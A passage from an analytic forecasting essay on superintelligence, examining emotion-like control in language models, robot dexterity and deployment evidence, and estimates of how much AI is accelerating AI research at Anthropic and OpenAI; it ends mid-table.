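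Emotion representations are also common in language models, so they are probably not what is missing for superintelligence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated Anthropic's findings in two openly available models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 on how positive or negative each emotion is. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had the expected effect in all nine models tested, including the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic.

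### Whether these representations do the work of emotion

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that what Anthropic found in Claude falls short of working emotions. Emotions help people to interpret a situation and then reorganise how they process it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross see only mixed evidence that Claude interprets situations in this way, and no sign that it reorganises its processing. Its emotion vectors influence the next word much as any other information in the conversation does, and the structure of the computation stays the same for every word.

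They have a good point about persistence, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the user's or a fictional character's. But the researchers suggest that persistence may be the wrong test for a language model, which can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to instead of staying in one state.

The objection is also weaker for agents than for single responses. An agent that takes hundreds of steps can change what it examines, how long it deliberates and when it gives up, even if each word takes the same computation. When Sun and colleagues moderately raised the intensity of emotion, their agent revised its plans 46.0% less often, although they imposed this change from outside. Better evidence would be an agent that becomes more cautious by itself when a situation turns dangerous, stays cautious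 until the danger passes and does better work as a result.

### Three positions on what is necessary

Some theorists hold that any intelligence needs emotion to cope with the real world. *Analysis of a model of emotions* describes several who thought a machine would need emotions to survive if it had needs to satisfy, faced constant difficulties, and had limited power and knowledge. Damasio's brain-damaged patients seem to support this view, but their cases show only that human brains work badly after losing a part that evolved with the rest. A machine with a different design might not need emotion.

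A more modest position is that only emotion's control function is necessary. Any machine with limited computing power has to decide what to work on, when to stop and what should interrupt it. Far more computing power wouldn't remove the problem, because there would still be more possible lines of thought than the machine could follow. This position is close to Simon's view and fits the evidence best.

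Others might say that neither is necessary. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) quotes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligence doesn't need to love, fear or resent anything. But the thesis is about which goals a machine has, and a machine with very strange goals would still have to set priorities among the steps towards them. Sutskever's remark that developers can do without a value function supports this position better, but he was talking about training, and a slower method may be useless when each attempt takes years.

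None of these positions settles whether a machine would feel anything. Anthropic stresses that its experiments don't show whether models have subjective experiences, and a program's avoidance of deck B isn't evidence that it dreads a loss. The forecast doesn't depend on the answer, because Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. His definition includes social skills, so a superintelligence would have to understand people's feelings, but it could do that without having feelings itself.

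If superintelligence required feeling, nobody could predict when it would arrive, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine has feelings or is getting closer to having them. That possibility deserves only a little weight, because no experiment has identified a task that requires feeling in addition to the functions that usually go with it.

If only the control function is necessary, emotion adds little delay beyond the time it takes to give machines good judgement. Simple versions of the function already exist. The difficult part is knowing what matters, and agents show the same weakness when they fail to abandon a bad research plan. A forecaster should therefore avoid counting this weakness twice. If someone gives machines a 70% chance of good enough judgement by 2036 and a 70% chance of good enough emotion-like control, multiplying the two gives 49%, which is right only if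 the two are independent. If they are largely the same ability, the chance of both is close to 70%.

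## Checking what machines can do in the physical world

The fourth premise concerns robots and other physical machines. How much it matters depends on why a superintelligence would need a body. It might need one to be intelligent at all, to learn certain skills, or only to build and move things in large quantities.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

In 1993 Moravec thought building robots would be the fastest way to build intelligence. Animals could see and move long before they could reason, and he wanted engineers to add abilities in the same order. He also expected physical experience to help machines understand language. A robot told that the bath was running would simulate the rising water, predict the overflow and go to turn off the tap. He thought ordinary computers would later benefit from what robots had learned.

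So far, language models have helped robotics more than the reverse. Developers trained these models largely on text and code, and the models went on to prove famous conjectures without handling physical objects. By November 2026, language models also ranked first and second in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed only for robots, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which sells robot evaluations.

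Manual skills are a harder case. The Chinese report 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in October 2026 in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. Given a hint about how to hold it, such as by the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands. It had surely read that pots have handles, so it probably failed to apply something it knew. Other knowledge, such as how hard a surgeon presses on a particular tissue, may never have been put into words. To learn that, a machine would need data from instruments or robots, though other people could own the robots.

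The physical premise matters most for acting at scale. Even then, a superintelligence could begin by relying on human labor. For example, it could design a chip factory and have people build it, as any engineering company does. The number of willing workers and the speed at which they work would limit what it could do, but it would still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

### Moravec's observation

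Perception and movement have turned out to be harder for machines than reasoning. According to Moravec, by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. Two decades later, desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster level, but the machines engineers could build to move the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

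Moravec explained this by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended to die, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They think chess is difficult and picking up a pawn is easy because everyone can pick up a pawn.

In Scientific American in 2008, he also said that his view that enough computing power would eventually solve the problem would be in doubt if robots kept failing at some human or animal skill even after their computers matched the whole brain. Computers have now passed most estimates of the brain's processing rate, but robots still can't load a dishwasher reliably. This is only weak evidence against his view, because robots have also lacked the training data that language models had.

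### Robots in tests

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes, after which it may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

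GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without moving a package. If those walks count as successes, 40 of Astra's 61 successes came from four tasks, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the others. In 90 attempts, the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

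Simulators model friction and soft materials only roughly, so tests on real machines deserve more weight. The robotics company XDOF had language models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

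Playground found the same acceleration across many tests. It measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores π0, the leading robot model of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and then about every five weeks from September 2026. On five tests the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months.

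The best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in the data, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts. Each attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs about $12, so a model that succeeded nine times in ten would need about one-ninth of the time and money per finished task, even if the robot moved no faster.

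Playground projects that this will happen within a year if the recent pace continues. At the slower two-year pace, the best model would finish about a quarter of the tasks. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and much of the gain came from two models released eight days apart. Playground suspects that developers have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, the jump may reflect the easy early gains of a new effort, which OpenAI's loss figures may also show in pretraining.

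How a model connects to the robot also affects the results. In tests before the autumn releases, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In the October simulation, language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models did worse than Paimon, a specialised model, at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Removing the record of earlier actions also worsened performance. A model that put a block in a box in all four layouts with the record succeeded in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

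Delay is another weakness. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models are slow between commands and depend on internet connections. A pause of several seconds would matter a great deal if a robot had to catch a falling patient, but it does no harm in a task like painting. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra, after five attempts, painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph with a cheap robot arm.

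### A factory trial

In July 2026 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a model that could control a whole humanoid for the first time, making it walk and crouch as well as use its hands. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the robots still needed to move faster and that the company was still working towards human-level dexterity. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. The results below come from the company's own tests. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reported those for the July model, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported those for the November one.

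| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | July | 92% |
| Screwing a light bulb in | July | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | July | 44% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | November | 93%, up from 0% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | November | 75%, up from 29% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | November | 52%, up from 0% |

The light bulb example shows how misleading one impressive video can be. A person who can unscrew a bulb can nearly always put one in, but the robot was much worse at putting bulbs in than at unscrewing them, probably because it had to line up the thread first.

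In a proof of concept, the November model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25 trials, for example, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

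It matters just as much whether the figure describes one bracket or a full set. Suppose a set has ten brackets, the robot places each correctly 96% of the time, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.96 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

If a robot succeeds at 96% of individual steps and its failures are independent, it would make at least one mistake in about a third of ten-step sets. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would be under 2%. To complete ten steps without a mistake 96% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.6% of individual steps.

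A robot that can detect a failed step and retry it once is much more reliable. If the second attempt also has a 96% chance of success, both attempts fail only 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04), and the chance of completing ten steps rises to about 98%. Recovering from errors can therefore improve reliability more than moving more precisely does. But a retry doesn't help if the first attempt broke a glass, and real failures often repeat because their cause is still there.

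### What demonstrations leave out

A company that shows a robot working for five minutes doesn't have to show who set it up, how many attempts failed, or who had to step in afterwards. Such failures matter to buyers. According to Moravec, companies that tried to sell mobile robots found that customers routinely rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Customers would forgive a breakdown if the robot had lasted six months.

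A 96% success rate falls far short of that standard. A robot that does one job a minute for 16 hours a day does about 173,000 jobs in six months. To have an even chance of finishing them without a breakdown, it must break down on no more than about four jobs in a million. A 4% failure rate is 10,000 times as high. The comparison overstates the gap, since most dropped brackets don't require a specialist to visit, but it shows how much work remains after a successful trial.

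Longer deployments provide more evidence. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in over 1,250 hours of operation. The company aimed to place more than 99% of them correctly in each shift. The work was repetitive handling of sheet metal. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced a part about every 80 minutes.

To be useful, a machine also has to save more labour than it creates. Some Japanese care homes that tried robots found that staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and the homes usually stopped using the robots within days, according to an article by Samuel Greengard quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*

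Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, most of them made in China. Buyers use many of them for research, education and entertainment, so shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have by far the best record of any robot that works among the public. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but the sample is large and comes from ordinary streets.

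In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Later that month it issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

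Waymo's cars avoid common human errors, such as looking at a phone, but they do badly in some rare situations that a person would understand at once. When one car misreads a situation, the others are likely to misread it too, because they run the same software.

The history of driverless cars also suggests that the last few per cent can take a long time. In October 1995 the experimental vehicle Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the way. Three decades later, driverless cars still can't go everywhere that people drive. Progress from 96% in factories should be quicker, because Navlab V ran on a laptop and today's robots can use far more computing power. But the work of a robot nurse or electrician may be harder than driving, because it involves touching things all day, while a car mostly has to avoid them.

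### Touch and training data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks a poor sense of touch will hold robots back for a long time. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. People use them constantly to adjust their grip, and with numb fingers even lighting a match is difficult. Engineers have decades of experience recording images and sound, but nothing comparable for touch. Brooks therefore doubts that robots can learn dexterity from videos of people working. In January 2026 he predicted that robot hands in practical use would remain far inferior to human ones beyond 2036.

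There is already some evidence that robots can do delicate tasks without a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says he chose tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they required a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got a robot to do them using only cameras. A person controlled the robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. Holson said he had wildly underestimated what was possible without touch.

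Brooks's claim in Greengard's article that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics is less convincing, because language models now lead Playground's index. Still, their failures with dishes and laundry fit his point about dexterity. Putting a key in a lock is also a different kind of job from feeling for a vein or a loose wire behind a wall, because the lock holds still and vision won't be enough to find the vein or wire.

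Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of data. In a 2025 essay in Science Robotics, he estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less training data, and a person who controls a robot to produce examples generates only eight hours of data in eight hours of work.

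One of the largest collections announced in 2025, from the company Generalist AI, held 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and people handling objects and was growing by 10,000 hours a week. If Goldberg's figure means reading day and night, it comes to about 876 million hours, which would take almost 1,700 years to collect at that rate.

An hour of handling objects isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, so 876 million hours isn't a sensible target. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much faster a large fleet could collect data. If 13,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would reach the total in about nine years. A million robots would take 44 days. But much of that data would be of little use, because a model learns almost nothing new from the ten-thousandth hour of sorting the same brackets.

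Developers have other ways to reduce the gap. Generalist AI found that its models' errors fell predictably as it added data, much as they do for language models, so more recordings should keep helping. Simulation can produce practice quickly and has worked very well for walking. Goldberg agrees but thinks simulation has helped much less with handling objects, where small errors in modeling contact and friction ruin the training. Video is plentiful, but it doesn't record forces, and a program has to infer three-dimensional movements from flat images.

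The best reply to Goldberg may be that robots now need less new data. Google DeepMind can adapt a model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The language models in Artificial Analysis' test had only five practice episodes for each task, but they started with a good deal of information about objects and rooms.

On this evidence, robots seem unlikely to outperform a good nurse or electrician at the whole job by 2036. They would need better hands and better models, and then years of reliable work around people. Such robots seem quite possible by 2046. Results improved so quickly in autumn 2026 that forecasters should be less confident in the 2036 forecast than the summer's evidence would have justified.

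### How fast the number of robots could grow

One excellent robot would have little effect on the world. Robots would have to number in the hundreds of millions to do a large share of physical work, and growth from a small base takes time even when it is exponential. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Suppose 20,000 humanoids are in use at the end of 2026.

| Time to double | Robots in 2036 | Robots in 2046 | Thousandfold increase |
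|---|---|---|---|
| One year | about 20 million | about 21 billion | 2036 |
| Three years | about 200,000 | about 2 million | 2056 |

Twenty million robots would equal roughly half a percent of the world's workforce, although a robot that worked through the night could do more than one person's job. Twenty-one billion robots is more than anyone is likely to want, so growth would slow before reaching that number. On the slower path, people would still do almost all physical work throughout the period the claim covers.

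Omdia forecasts that annual shipments of humanoid robots will reach 2.6 million in 2035, 200 times the 2025 figure. That would mean doubling about every 16 months. Older kinds of robot have grown far more slowly. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, up 9% in a year, a rate at which the number doubles every eight years. But those robots mostly do fixed jobs such as welding, and a robot that could learn any manual job would have many more buyers.

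The research organisation Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that growth could become much faster once robots build robots. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers so well that physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Forethought estimates that this whole system could copy itself about once a year, given today's physical technology and AI that does all the thinking. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

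The middle stage requires robots to make everything that goes into a robot, including the motors, the chips and the machines that make those parts. Suppose they can make everything except precision gearboxes, and the supply of gearboxes doubles every three years. Once the spare gearboxes run out, the number of robots also doubles every three years, however fast the rest of the factory works. Mines, power stations and building permits could limit growth in the same way. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks argued that physical equipment spreads slowly because it is expensive and owners keep it for decades.

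Forethought can reply that new factories don't have to wait for old ones to wear out, and that a very capable AI would look for ways to redesign the gearbox or do without it. Governments might also waive permits if they feared falling behind a rival. These answers are reasonable explanations of how growth could speed up, but they don't establish a doubling time of one year. No industry of comparable complexity has kept up that pace for a decade.

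The estimate also assumes that AI can already do all the thinking involved. An AI that capable would be close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, or would already meet it. Robots building robots could therefore shorten the wait between superintelligence and machines that outdo people physically, but they would do little to make superintelligence arrive sooner.

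## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of AI extend past trends. If AI does enough of the work of improving AI, progress will be faster than they predict. In November 2026 METR, the AI evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast and much of the case for superintelligence before 2030 rely on that estimate. People often defend or attack it with figures that measure something else.

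### Four quantities that people confuse

Suppose a researcher tests one idea at a time. Each idea takes one day to plan and interpret, four days to program and five days to run on the company's chips. An AI then takes over the programming and does it almost instantly. Four ways of measuring the change give very different answers:

- *Code written by AI* rises from nothing to 100%.
- *Tasks led by AI* rise to one in three, if planning, programming and running the experiment count as one task each.
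- *Researcher productivity* rises fivefold, because each idea now takes one day of the researcher's work instead of five.
- *The pace of AI progress* rises by at most two-thirds, because each idea still takes six days from start to finish instead of ten. If half the company's progress comes from larger training runs, which the AI does nothing to speed up, the pace rises by only a third.

The researcher could avoid the wait by testing several ideas at once, but that takes more chips.

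Companies mostly publish figures for code and tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate. Those ratings may be too high, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. The estimate also doesn't show whether Claude led the work that had been holding up progress.

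OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, Fortune (2026) reported. But people had to help with more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI, and OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success-rate charts. OpenAI's experimenters each ran more experiments in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. They also had more computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents.

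### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes this to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. This definition makes exaggeration easier to spot, and Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the staff had a fourfold gain in this sense.

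Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what eight times as much code might mean:

1. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
2. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output depends on the amount of code raised to the power of 0.5 and the amount of other work raised to the same power. If only the code increases, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.
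3. Research also needs computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If computing stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

Eight times as much code therefore implies that the pace of research less than doubles. In this model, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast for the pace to double.

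Kwa's figure of 2.8 hardly changed when he tested a wide range of assumptions about how far code can substitute for other work, such as thinking. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eliminating coding time would at most double the time left for other work, so staff would have had no use for more than twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, which suggests that the proportions are not fixed.

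The quality of the code is a bigger worry. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.8 gives about 4.4, which lowers the estimated gain in researcher productivity to about two. Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have redone a project's entire statistical method to make a single check. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

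### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the pace of progress more directly, by looking at how fast Anthropic's models had improved. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and records of AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

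Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, a pace of 1.9 means it now rises by 19.

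| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too steep, so 1.9 would be an overestimate. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 less informative about Anthropic.

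The choice of starting period matters too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So people could nearly double the pace of improvement without much help from AI. METR's starting period begins at almost the same time, so that earlier speed-up can't explain the more recent one, but a period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 still could.

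METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

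Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

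METR has some reason to avoid offending a company whose cooperation it needs, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Scores for the newest unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which makes a lasting change more likely than a one-off result from a single model.

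Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. Its public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the unredacted version said the factor had plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

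### Evidence from harder tasks and from pretraining

Two weeks later, METR published a broader test of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take people. Time horizons had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. The new test added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

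The models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but did worse at work where success was hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is part of AI research, so METR's estimate of a doubling may not apply to some of the work that matters most.

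Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration from OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure that avoids the problem of benchmarks that developers have trained for. This is not evidence that OpenAI's overall progress became seven times as fast. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. After such a slow period, a return to normal progress in pretraining looks like a huge acceleration. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during those years, and its figures may not fully correct for that.

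The record can't show what caused the change either. gw's preferred explanation is that a backlog of research was applied all at once, which could have happened without AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large training run, which outsiders think usually takes three or four months. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so he seems to expect most of AI's contribution to pretraining to come later. The loss figures are good evidence that progress has sped up at a second company, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

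### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that AI must be speeding up researchers enormously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling:

1. Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
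2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest improvements come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. She guesses that researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast.

Cotra's figure is higher than Kwa's 3.5 because his covers only the pace of research, not the progress that comes from larger training runs. She notes that hers is close to the result of informal Slack polls at Anthropic, where staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. But her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. If something else caused part of it, researchers wouldn't have to be ten times as fast to explain the rest, and the match with the polls could be a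 coincidence.

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an article explaining them, but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training but not in computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

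A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts AI's share below half. It uses Greenblatt's model and assumes that Anthropic increases computing in proportion to the gain in labour, which gives labour 55% of the credit and computing 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio gives AI 44% and computing 36%, with the other 20% still unexplained.

The estimate of AI's share depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by a Claude model, reports Tadepalli's caveat that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli thinks that unlikely. One researcher's remark to METR about being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" suggests that chips have become more important as coding has become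 easier. Still, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its computing for experiments grew, so the 44% figure comes from a model of what a sensible company would do.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made the researchers faster, the extra experiments would not have happened without AI, and METR could fairly credit AI with all the resulting progress. For a forecast, it is better to count the effect of the extra chips separately from AI's direct help, because a company can run out of chips to move from other work even while its models keep improving.

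Tadepalli finds the polls reporting a 12-fold productivity gain impossible to believe. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be better off losing 91% of its experimental computing, or 98% of its researchers, than giving up its best models. He suspects that the wording of the question encourages large answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold gain, but wouldn't claim the same gain for all his work.

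OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In Greenblatt's model, losing 30% of computing power slows research to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its previous pace, and researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up the difference. Tadepalli calculates that a gain of this size speeds up overall progress by only 10 to 12%, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

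His figure of 1.3 is too low for everything AI contributes, because the researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. It better reflects the change since late 2025, the period METR was trying to explain, but it applies to OpenAI, not Anthropic. It also depends on people's guesses about how they would manage with fewer colleagues, which few of them have tried.

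Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, whose public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months before he wrote. He had stopped counting it as a serious competitor, but its new Gemini models have since caught up on benchmarks. If better internal models were the main source of faster progress, he argues, the companies that had them should have pulled further ahead. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. Its progress is also compatible with a speed-up that all three companies share, since one company can catch up while the others also accelerate. The argument counts mainly against the idea that a small lead in AI quickly becomes a large one.

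Estimates of AI's speedup depend on two disputed numbers, how much the pace has increased and what share of that increase comes from AI. Each estimate in the table is the increase multiplied by AI's share, plus the old pace of 1.

| Overall pace | If AI accounts for 44% | If AI accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
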